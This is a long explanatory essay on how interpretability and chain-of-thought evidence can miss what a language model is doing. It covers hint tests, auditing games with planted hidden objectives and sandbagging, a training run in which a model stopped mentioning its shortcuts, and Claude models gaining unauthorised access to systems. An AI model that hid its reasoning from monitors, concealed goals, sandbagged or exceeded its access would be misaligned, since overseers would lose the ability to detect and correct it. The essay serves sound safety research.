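*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described one way such a mistake can arise. A popular test swaps a pattern of activations between prompts, as causal abstraction does, and it can succeed with a pattern that the model doesn't use.

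Suppose neuron 1 is at 1 for prompts about Seattle and −1 for prompts about Rome, but no later part of the network responds to it. Neuron 2 is always at 0, although a rise in it would make the model answer "Seattle". A researcher tests the pattern in which both neurons rise together. Copying that pattern from a Seattle prompt, (1, 0), into a Rome prompt, (−1, 0), adds 1 to each neuron and gives (0, 1). Neuron 2 has risen, so the model answers "Seattle". The researcher concludes that the pattern carries the city, but neuron 2 never moves in normal use, so the model must be getting the city from somewhere else.

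Copying either neuron alone would have revealed the problem in this example, because neither changes the output. Makelov and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2's gift-giving task and in the recall of facts. They also argued that Meng and colleagues' edits can work the same way, which would explain why edits succeed in layers where tracing finds nothing.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad because good explanations can also meet it. A real feature may involve some activity that later layers ignore. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patterns. The two sides disagree about how common the problem is and what to call it, but neither wants to abandon the test. Makelov and colleagues included an example from the gift-giving task where it works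 as intended. They knew where to look, and could recognise the success, because Wang and colleagues had already mapped the circuit for that task.

### Neurons that changed meaning with the dataset

A common way to interpret a neuron is to run a large collection of sentences through the model and read the ones that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) did this for neurons in BERT's final layer. The top sentences often had an obvious theme, but the same neuron could appear to have a different theme when the researchers used a different collection of sentences.

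The top ten out of 100,000 sentences are 0.01% of the collection, and they depend on what it contains. A neuron's top sentences might all be about dates of birth if the collection is an encyclopedia, and about people leaving rooms if it is a set of novels. Someone who used only the encyclopedia would see only part of what the neuron responds to, like someone who had seen the "Colorado" neuron respond only to Colorado.

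Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguished patterns in BERT's activations that represent a concept only within one dataset from patterns that represent it across all datasets. They didn't conclude that the activations are meaningless, and *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, notes that they found evidence of both kinds of pattern.

Later researchers have tried to avoid the problem by choosing neurons and data more carefully. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that make a particular next token more likely, which should behave more consistently, and took its examples from at least two kinds of text. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still mislead researchers if its strongest activations all come from one kind of text.

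### Which kinds of evidence missed the errors?

We can't estimate from these cases how often published explanations are wrong. Researchers mostly recheck famous results, and a recheck that finds nothing new is harder to publish. Suppose a field has produced 200 explanations, and researchers have published rechecks of ten and found serious errors in eight. The share of all 200 with a serious error could be anything from 4% to 99%.

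Ablation was good at showing which parts of a network mattered, but Chughtai's and Stander's teams could agree on that and still disagree about what the parts did. In another case, a formula that explained three quarters of a network's output turned out to describe the wrong algorithm. More evidence of the same kind wouldn't have helped much in either case. For example, a hundred more ablations of important neurons would have fitted both accounts of the shuffling networks.

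Researchers found most of the errors by testing a case where a rival explanation gave a different prediction, or by changing the data. Both are hard for the original team. They would have little reason to compare 10 + 3 with 7 + 6 unless they had already thought of the Pizza algorithm. Writing a proof can reveal that an explanation is incomplete before anyone has a better one, but so far this has worked only on very small networks.

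Some rechecks also showed that researchers had been too pessimistic. Multiplication networks were easier to understand than they looked, and Cammarata says the same of the neuron for cats and cars. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, it was also too pessimistic to take the Clock and the Pizza as a sign that every network might need its own explanation. But their recheck is only a year old and could also be wrong.

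The researchers also differed in how well they judged the completeness of their explanations. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had "fully" explained their network, and Stander and colleagues that they had "completely" explained theirs. In both cases, later researchers found a missing piece in the same kind of network. Wang and colleagues, who studied a much larger model, said at the outset that their explanation had gaps. Later researchers found many problems with how to measure that circuit, but had no claim of completeness to correct.

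## Does a model's written reasoning reveal what we are missing?

A large language model's chain of thought is often not a faithful account of its reasoning. Because it is in plain English, people who rely on it can believe they understand the model much better than they do. If it were always faithful, researchers could read in it much of what they now have to reverse-engineer from weights and activations, as they did to explain how small networks add numbers.

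Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications, and the model rejects one. According to its chain of thought, the applicant has two years of experience, the advert asks for five, and the company should therefore reject her. A manager can check these steps and find nothing wrong. But if the model accepts the same application under a different name, her experience didn't decide the outcome. The manager saw a good argument for rejecting her and assumed it was what caused the rejection. Following the argument probably also made him feel he understood the decision.

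*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets two conditions for faithful reasoning. The text must determine the answer, and it must include everything in the prompt that affects the answer. The screening model's reasoning fails the second condition because the name affected the answer and the text left it out. Neither condition requires a record of every activation. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) ask only that a model mention the key factors behind its answer, though they admit that "key" is vague.

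Some evidence suggests that models also break the first condition. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) collected cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The two pieces of reasoning were 96% as similar as those from cases where the answer stayed the same. If nearly the same text can precede either answer, most of it doesn't determine which one the model gives. But similarity scores are crude, since one added "not" can reverse an argument while barely changing its score. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

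### The hint test

The usual test of the second condition is to plant a hint in the prompt. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question first without a hint, then with one that pointed to a wrong option, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switched to C, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Claude Sonnet 4 then read the model's reasoning and judged whether the model had acknowledged relying on the hint.

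The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chen and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring answers, in settings where models could score well by exploiting hints. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

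Young found much higher rates. Across 10,276 answers influenced by a hint, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models didn't consistently acknowledge hints more often. DeepSeek-R1 did so 74.8% of the time, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported for a model of the same name. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement.

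The choice of judge matters. Young also graded the answers with a two-step method that accepted any reasoning containing telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by the two-step method |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
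| An answer hidden in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A model's written reasoning can mention a professor without stating that the model followed him, which probably explains much of the difference in the second row. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models by one method and first by the other.

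The test can also make models look less faithful than they are. Adding any sentence to a prompt can change an answer the model was unsure of. Suppose that happens on 30 of the 498 questions and a third of the new answers match the hint by chance. The test would count those ten answers as influenced by the hint even though its content played no part, and the model would be right not to mention it. The test counted only about 54 answers per model as influenced by the hint about an earlier answer, so excluding ten would raise an acknowledgement rate of 35.5% to about 44%. On the other hand, the test misses every case in which a hint strengthens an answer the model was already going to give.

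Anyone who wants to use these rates has to ask how much a model's silence about a hint should reassure them. Suppose a hint changes 30% of a model's answers, and the model never mentions a hint that it didn't use. If it acknowledges 39% of the hints it did use, the chance that the hint changed an answer whose reasoning doesn't mention it is:

(0.3 × 0.61) ÷ (0.3 × 0.61 + 0.7) ≈ 21%

At 74.8%, the chance is about 10%. Silence therefore lowers an auditor's suspicion from 30% to either 21% or about 10%, depending on which study of DeepSeek-R1 she trusts. An explicit acknowledgement is much stronger evidence than silence.

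People who see only a model's final answer learn less than those who also see its reasoning. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a simpler possible explanation is that short answers to multiple-choice questions omit most details.

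Developers can train models to mention hints more often. *CRoS* (2026) describes one such method and gives examples where a model trained with it mentions the hint, while a model trained another way gives the same wrong answer without mentioning the hint. But models may learn to report hints without learning to report other influences. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues cite a method that brought a gain of 35 percentage points on hints but only two on more general questions. Outside the laboratory, researchers haven't planted the influence, so they don't know what to look for. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, such as whether A is longer than B and whether B is longer than A,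 with a different argument each time.

### Tasks that need the writing

A multiple-choice question with a hint is an unfair test in one respect, because the model doesn't need to reason in order to copy the hint. It can choose the hinted answer immediately and then write an argument for it. By contrast, someone multiplying two ten-digit numbers can't do it in her head, so the figures on her notepad are part of the calculation, and anyone who reads them can see how she got her result.

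Emmons and colleagues made this argument for language models in 2025. They held that most known failures of written reasoning came from tasks the model could do without it. In their own experiments, the model needed the written reasoning, and monitors caught nearly everything. Bürger and colleagues also cite work by Baker and colleagues in which monitors that read the reasoning of leading models reliably caught them cheating on coding tasks. Written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it is incomplete, because a monitor can catch cheating as long as the model writes something that reveals it.

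Bürger and colleagues then looked for failures on tasks where the model does need its written reasoning. In one task, a model reads a patient's details and laboratory results and chooses among ten thyroid conditions. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning first. For each case, they deleted one detail, such as the patient's sex, and had the model answer many times with the detail and many times without it.

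To see how the calculation works, suppose the model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The smallest share of correct answers that the detail must have influenced is:

(0.5 − 0.4) ÷ 0.5 = 20%

A model that reports its key influences should therefore give the patient's sex as a reason in at least 20% of its correct answers. In the real cases where the effect was large enough to measure, this minimum averaged 19% for sex and 24% for an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone that doctors prescribe) for the small model Qwen3-8B. The model almost never gave either as a reason.

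A model isn't necessarily wrong to use a patient's sex in a diagnosis. But a hospital that wanted to know whether it had done so would have got the wrong answer from the model's written reasoning, even though the model couldn't have made the diagnosis without writing that reasoning.

The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry affect the diagnosis mostly by changing what the model writes, rather than by silently changing its answer at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written when the prompt didn't give the patient's sex, then added the sex to the prompt while holding the reasoning fixed. This produced only about 7% of the full effect, and about 14% for the thyroxine entry. A doctor can be influenced in the same way if knowing that a patient is a woman makes him dwell on one test result and pass over another, although he records only the results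 in his notes.

Bürger and colleagues now think it is useful to ask how much written work a particular influence requires. A slight bias needs no written steps of its own, but a model might need many consecutive steps to plan a complicated deception, and they expect its text to be most revealing in such cases. This is still a hypothesis, and their experiments covered only harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters. Their scoring would also give full marks to a model that claimed every detail influenced it.

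If they are right, written reasoning is better evidence about elaborate misbehaviour than about bias. How long this stays true depends partly on what models can do without writing. Lindsey described Claude Mythos 5.2 as much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so more of its reasoning can presumably stay hidden than theirs could.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

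Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Models sometimes take shortcuts, such as writing a program that passes the grader's tests without doing the job, and developers may penalise these shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which such a penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

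According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

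If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The silent ones would have increased about fourfold, from about 11 to 46.

This was a small run that didn't produce a released model, and one run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. But in a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the part of training that gave the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which makes the penalty the likely cause of the effect. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

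Google could measure the damage because it could recognise shortcuts from the solutions alone. If a behaviour left no trace in the output, a developer would have only the written reasoning to check, and couldn't tell from a drop in mentions whether the model had stopped misbehaving or stopped writing about it.

Developers may also fail to notice how much control a model has over its written reasoning. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any other current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for it didn't exist yet.

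### Asking a model how it did something

If the text before an answer doesn't explain it, a user can ask the model how it got the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation with its actual computation for 36 + 59. The model answered without writing any steps, and they traced which features led to the answer.

The features formed two paths. One estimated the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5. The model needed both, because the first path was too imprecise to separate 92 from 95 and the second didn't distinguish 95 from 25. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

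When asked how it had reached its answer, the model generated an explanation based on the method taught in school, in which it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. A user who checked the arithmetic and the answer would find no mistake, but the researchers' graph showed nothing like carrying a 1.

Lindsey and colleagues argue that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but training shaped its method of adding without anyone describing that method. The reply need not be a lie, because the model may not have access to the method it used.

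In the addition example, the model explained its method after answering, which differs from a chain of thought. If it had written out the carrying before it answered, it could have used those written digits, and the schoolbook explanation might have been true.

Karvonen and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether models can report what drives their behaviour. They built an automated investigator that looks for odd behaviour in real conversations and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum, which takes two inputs named "max" and "min". It multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the same error in one of 30 attempts,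 so the names had misled the model.

They then showed models their own conversations and asked whether a given edit would have changed what they did. Training on thousands of such questions made two models much better at answering them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, both came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the conversation.

This improvement could have come from introspection or from learning facts about the model that anyone could learn. To find out which, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own, so the researchers found no sign that either model had private information about itself. They describe earlier results as mixed, and larger models might do better.

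Free-form explanations were less successful. The larger of the two trained models, Qwen3.5-397B, improved from 59% to 68% accuracy at saying whether a planted hint had caused its answer, but the smaller model didn't improve. The trained models' explanations of their other behaviour helped weak models predict that behaviour but misled strong models, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often false.

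### Putting activations into words

Researchers can try to translate a model's activations instead of asking the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The first describes an activation in English, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards them for accurate reconstruction, much as with a sparse autoencoder, but uses a passage of text in place of the list of active features.

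The appeal is that anyone can read the result. But an accurate copy doesn't guarantee a true description, because the two models might pass some of the information through wording that means something else to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, even though training rewarded only the copy. This is evidence that the models rely partly on the text's ordinary meaning to produce the copy.

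Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such descriptions help predict a model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a claim that an edit would change what the model did. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed the rate by at most 15. Opus judged some claims from the conversation alone and others with one of three tools: a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

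None of the tools improved Opus's predictions. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and an overnight search for better instructions and settings didn't change the result. Opus did take the tools' output into account. The tools sometimes revealed something useful, such as that a model had memorised an association, but just as often they missed the relevant fact or pointed to the wrong one.

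The descriptions usually included both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For the true claims, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. In the randomNum example, a similar description would tell readers that the model had noticed the word "max" and was describing a range, but they would have to guess that noticing "max" led to the mistake in the range.

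These tools have done better in other tests, where researchers secretly train a model to have a strange habit and an auditor has to find it. Karvonen and colleagues think these habits are easier to find because they look out of place. For example, if a model has been trained to hide a secret word, that word may be active in an unrelated conversation. Ordinary mistakes usually come from something already in the prompt, so nothing stands out.

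Defenders say the tools are meant to suggest explanations, which researchers can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at the four published cases in which the natural language autoencoder had suggested an explanation, and report that Opus could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour. In one case, a model ignored a calculator's wrong result because it had already worked out the sum itself.

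The test may underestimate the tools, because changing the prompt could reveal every cause in it, and the predictor had already seen the prompt. Anthropic also uses these tools for questions that changing the prompt cannot settle, such as whether a model internally represents its situation as a possible test when its output never mentions one. A tool has more room to add new information on these questions, but researchers have no correct answers to check its output against.

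## Can any search show that nothing important has been missed?

Researchers can test whether a search misses a known behaviour by hiding one in a model and asking someone else to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means chasing high scores in training instead of doing what its developers want. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective investigated the model, and three found it.

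Auditors can find an objective that a model conceals, but four teams and one model are too few to show how often they would succeed. The same people can't repeat the audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate.

Each of their main models is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The experimenters planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They also used two kinds of training to discourage confessions, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

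The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the most useful extra tool. That tool had another AI model write many openings, which the investigated model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models, but less than the best text-based tools.

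Success also depended on how the experimenters had trained the model. Averaged over the tools, it ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest. These rates show how much an unsuccessful search is worth. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and her search would find it 58% of the time. If she doesn't find one, the chance falls to:

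(0.5 × 0.42) ÷ (0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5) ≈ 30%

If her search would find it 22.2% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%. She also can't tell which figure to use, because nobody knows which of these training methods best matches how a real problem would arise.

Repeating the search may not help much. Sixteen independent searches, each with a 22.2% chance of success, would find the behaviour at least once 98% of the time, but repeats of one search tend to miss the same things. Using ordinary chat, the agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but in one group of models it found scepticism about AI regulation in only one of 16. If a search always finds half of the behaviours and never finds the rest, its average success rate stays at 50% however often the auditor repeats it.

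### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose problems arise during general training. They planted each behaviour with short, narrow training, which other research has found changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. The changes behind a problem that developed gradually might be more spread out. Many of their models also readily disclosed the planted behaviour until the experimenters trained them not to, which suggests that the models had some knowledge of it. A model may have no such knowledge of a behaviour it acquired by accident.

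The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors in that study couldn't identify the sandbagging models without access to the models' internals. Jordan Taylor of AISI says that, in his personal view, auditors can usually find hidden goals that developers designed and the model is aware of. But he adds that researchers may be playing on "easy-mode" compared with what is to come.

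Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find, because the model may be trained not to admit to it when questioned, which doesn't happen with ordinary bad behaviour. An agent also gets no credit for finding a real problem that nobody planted, so the success rates may slightly understate how well it finds problems in general.

Researchers could instead test a search on mechanisms that arose naturally, treating published explanations as the correct answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues did this with six circuits, including the gift-giving circuit in GPT-2 small. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 designed its own experiments to work out what each part of a circuit did, and its explanations often matched the published ones.

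Some of the mismatches probably came from errors in the answer key. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that correctly rejected the published label would have lost marks.

Some of the matches were also suspect because Claude may have remembered the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the gift-giving circuit, it listed the parts and their roles from memory, though it hadn't mentioned recognising the task during its investigation. To test whether Claude was using the evidence, they mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so memory can't explain everything. With less scrambling, its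 accuracy barely fell, either because the pattern was still detectable or because Claude was relying on memory.

Researchers can reliably check whether a search finds mechanisms planted in a model, but those mechanisms may be unusually tidy. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal tests to six circuits from the research literature. The circuits written into models by hand fitted the ideal of a circuit, while those discovered in trained models fitted it to varying degrees. A search that does well on planted mechanisms may do worse on learned ones, where nobody can reliably check its results.

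### Estimating what two searches both missed

Even without a full list of what there is to find, researchers can learn something about how much they have missed by comparing two separate searches. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose Ana's team finds 12 problems in a model, Ben's team finds 10, and six are on both lists. Ben's team found six of Ana's 12, so it seems to find about half of all problems. If its ten problems are half of the total, the total is 20:

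12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different problems, so about four remain. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. If the lists had shared five problems instead of six, the estimate would be seven, and if they had shared seven, it would be two.

The calculation assumes that the problems Ana's team found are no easier for Ben's team to find than the others. Suppose the model has 20 more problems, all of which appear only in languages that neither team speaks. The true total is then 40, and 24 problems remain instead of four. But both lists stay the same, so the teams would still estimate 20 and could not tell from the lists that the estimate was wrong.

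The estimate can be badly wrong even if each team has some chance of finding every problem. Suppose each team has a 90% chance of finding each of ten easy problems and a 10% chance of finding each of ten hard ones. On average each team finds ten problems, and about eight are on both lists. The estimated total is 10 × 10 ÷ 8 = 12.5. Together the teams have found about 12, so they conclude that they have almost finished, although about eight of the 20 problems remain.

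Teams with different strengths cause the opposite error. If Ana's team is good at finding problems in conversations and Ben's at finding them in activations, they will share few problems and the estimate will be too high. *AuditBench* reports such a difference between two agents. The agent with ordinary chat was better at finding the concern for animal welfare (60 of 64 attempts against 37), but the agent that could also read transcripts from an automated testing tool was better at finding excessive deference to users (41 against 17).

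Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes overlapping searches. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It later realised that the scan had missed some relevant transcripts, and found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

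The formula gives 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4, which is encouraging because it implies that no incidents remain undiscovered. But a scan that catches only two thirds of such incidents would catch all four about 20% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the larger scan. A first stage selected transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed only those 9.2 million, under 2% of the total. The scan would have missed any incident without those signs.

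AISI similarly tested an automated cheating monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many cases it misses. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 known cases and then flags 90 new ones, the true number of new cases may be about 100. But people can only supply examples of cheating that they recognise, so this correction can't cover kinds that nobody has noticed. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

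### Proofs that allow for what nobody understands

A mathematical proof can overcome a shared blind spot because it has to allow for the worst that any unexplained part could do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of small networks into proofs of their minimum accuracy. They trained 151 networks to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues later turned explanations of the shuffling networks into the same kind of proof.

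The simplest proof is to try all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. But each extra number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64, so the method soon becomes impossible.

To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks do the task. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number that is one smaller, so the largest number gets most of the attention. It then copies what it attends to, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. A program that uses these facts can check combinations of just three numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and assume the worst about their order, instead of trying every input.

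| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs relied on more of the explanation, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers can test an explanation from any source this way, and that the test rewards both accuracy and simplicity, as surprise accounting does. The networks were 99.92% accurate, but the short proof guaranteed only 70.2% because the explanation didn't quite match the network everywhere.

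These concessions are the main reason the method is hard to scale. Networks contain small irregularities that look like noise and have no known explanation. Suppose 100 parts each contribute an error of 0.1, and the right answer scores 5 points higher than the next best. If the errors point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the total of about 1 is too small to change the answer. Without information about how the errors combine, a proof has to cover the case where they all point the same way. The total is then 10, which is more than the 5-point lead, so the proof can't guarantee the right answer. A large language model has far more parts, arranged in many layers, so the worst-case error grows quickly even if the actual errors stay small.

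A proof also covers only properties that someone has defined exactly, and nobody has done that for "never deceives the user" as they can for "outputs the largest number". Even the 95.3% guarantee doesn't establish what happens on up to 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, so it can't rule out a rare behaviour.

### How hard is it to find a complete circuit?

Researchers might settle for an algorithm that reliably finds the whole circuit behind a behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how much computation this takes in multilayer perceptrons. These are networks made of plain layers of neurons, and they also form part of most language models.

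One of their problems is to find a circuit, no larger than a given size, that by itself reproduces the network's output for a single input. They proved that this is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, contrary to a famous conjecture, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows at a manageable rate with the size of the network. A network with 1,000 neurons has 2<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, possible subsets of neurons, and there may be no shortcut that always avoids searching a vast number of them.

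Adolfi and colleagues also found that such searches remain unmanageable even for networks with few layers, or when a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one is acceptable. Several kinds of algorithm that are only probably right, or only probably fast, fail too. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every input can be even harder, because checking a single candidate may require another enormous search.

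All these results concern the worst case. They don't show that the circuits in trained networks are hard to find, since training may produce networks with a helpful structure. Companies routinely solve large timetabling problems, for example, even though timetabling is NP-hard in general. Adolfi and colleagues consider the worst case a sensible place to start because researchers don't yet know which helpful structure, if any, they can count on. They also show how to convert some circuit problems into better-studied problems that already have good practical methods.

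They found that some more modest problems are easy. For example, a researcher can switch off a network's neurons one at a time until the behaviour stops. This must happen at some point, because the whole network produces the behaviour and a network with every neuron switched off doesn't. The neurons still active just before that point are enough to produce the behaviour, and at least one of them, the next to be switched off, is essential to that set. For 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 tests. But the set may contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful, so the researcher may have much more to explain than necessary.

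Even deciding whether a circuit is complete is difficult. Wang and colleagues tested the gift-giving circuit by removing the same parts from it and from the whole model, then checking that the two still behaved alike. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* showed that an incomplete circuit can pass this test after researchers remove even more of it. Suppose parts A and B each add 1 to a score and part C subtracts 1, so the whole model scores 1. A circuit of A and B scores 2 and fails the test. A circuit of A alone scores 1, like the model, and both score 0 when researchers switch off A, so this circuit passes even though it leaves out two active parts, B and C, that cancel each other.

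### What successes and failures can prove

A single wrong prediction shows that an explanation is incomplete. However many correct predictions it makes, it may still fail on an input that hasn't been tried. Only a proof or a test of every input can rule that out, and neither is available for a large language model.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* describes a case in which a measurement revealed a gap in an explanation that a search for exceptions had missed. Researchers had explained an attention head in GPT-2 small as copy suppression, meaning that it makes the model less likely to repeat a word from earlier in the text. They set aside clear cases of this and sampled others in which the head helped a great deal. As far as one participant in the debate knew, they mostly found variants of copy suppression and no real exceptions. But when they restricted the head to copy suppression,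 they recovered only 77% of its effect, and a more specific version of the explanation recovered 30–40%.

A search that finds no failures is still evidence that failures are rare. If an auditor tries a million randomly chosen prompts and sees no failure, she can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below three in a million. But that figure applies only if people keep using the model with the same kinds of prompts.

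For that reason, testingthewaters wants interpretability researchers to test their explanations on unusual text, such as gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. The explanations should also help researchers predict the model's behaviour better than someone who has only read the prompt could. Passing these tests would be stronger evidence than success on another million ordinary prompts, because the tests cover conditions where an explanation is more likely to fail.

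A failed prediction can be misleading too. The experimenter may have pushed the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, or the judge may have scored the prediction incorrectly. Even a genuine failure shows that there is a gap in understanding without showing that the gap is large. The neuron that usually responds to Colorado sometimes responds to tornadoes, but researchers still understand part of what it does.

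In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) applies the same reasoning to models that might deceive their developers. Such a model could produce perfect outputs, so many people hoped that its internals would reveal the deception. Nanda once agreed, but now thinks that he and others were holding output tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Researchers who find no deception have to answer his question, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?"

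His claim allows for interpretability sometimes finding deception. By high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that tests of outputs can reach it either. The successes in auditing games are consistent with his view, since even with the best tool in *AuditBench*, the agent was wrong in 42% of attempts. A stronger agent with more time would presumably do better, but it would have to improve enormously to reach 99.9%.

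Nanda also says that he isn't very confident in his forecast, partly because large numbers of AI agents might one day inspect every feature in a model. Goodfire's agents, which write descriptions of neurons, are an early step in that direction. They make it less likely that a whole class of neurons goes unexamined, but someone could still miss a harmful behaviour that depends on many neurons that each look harmless.

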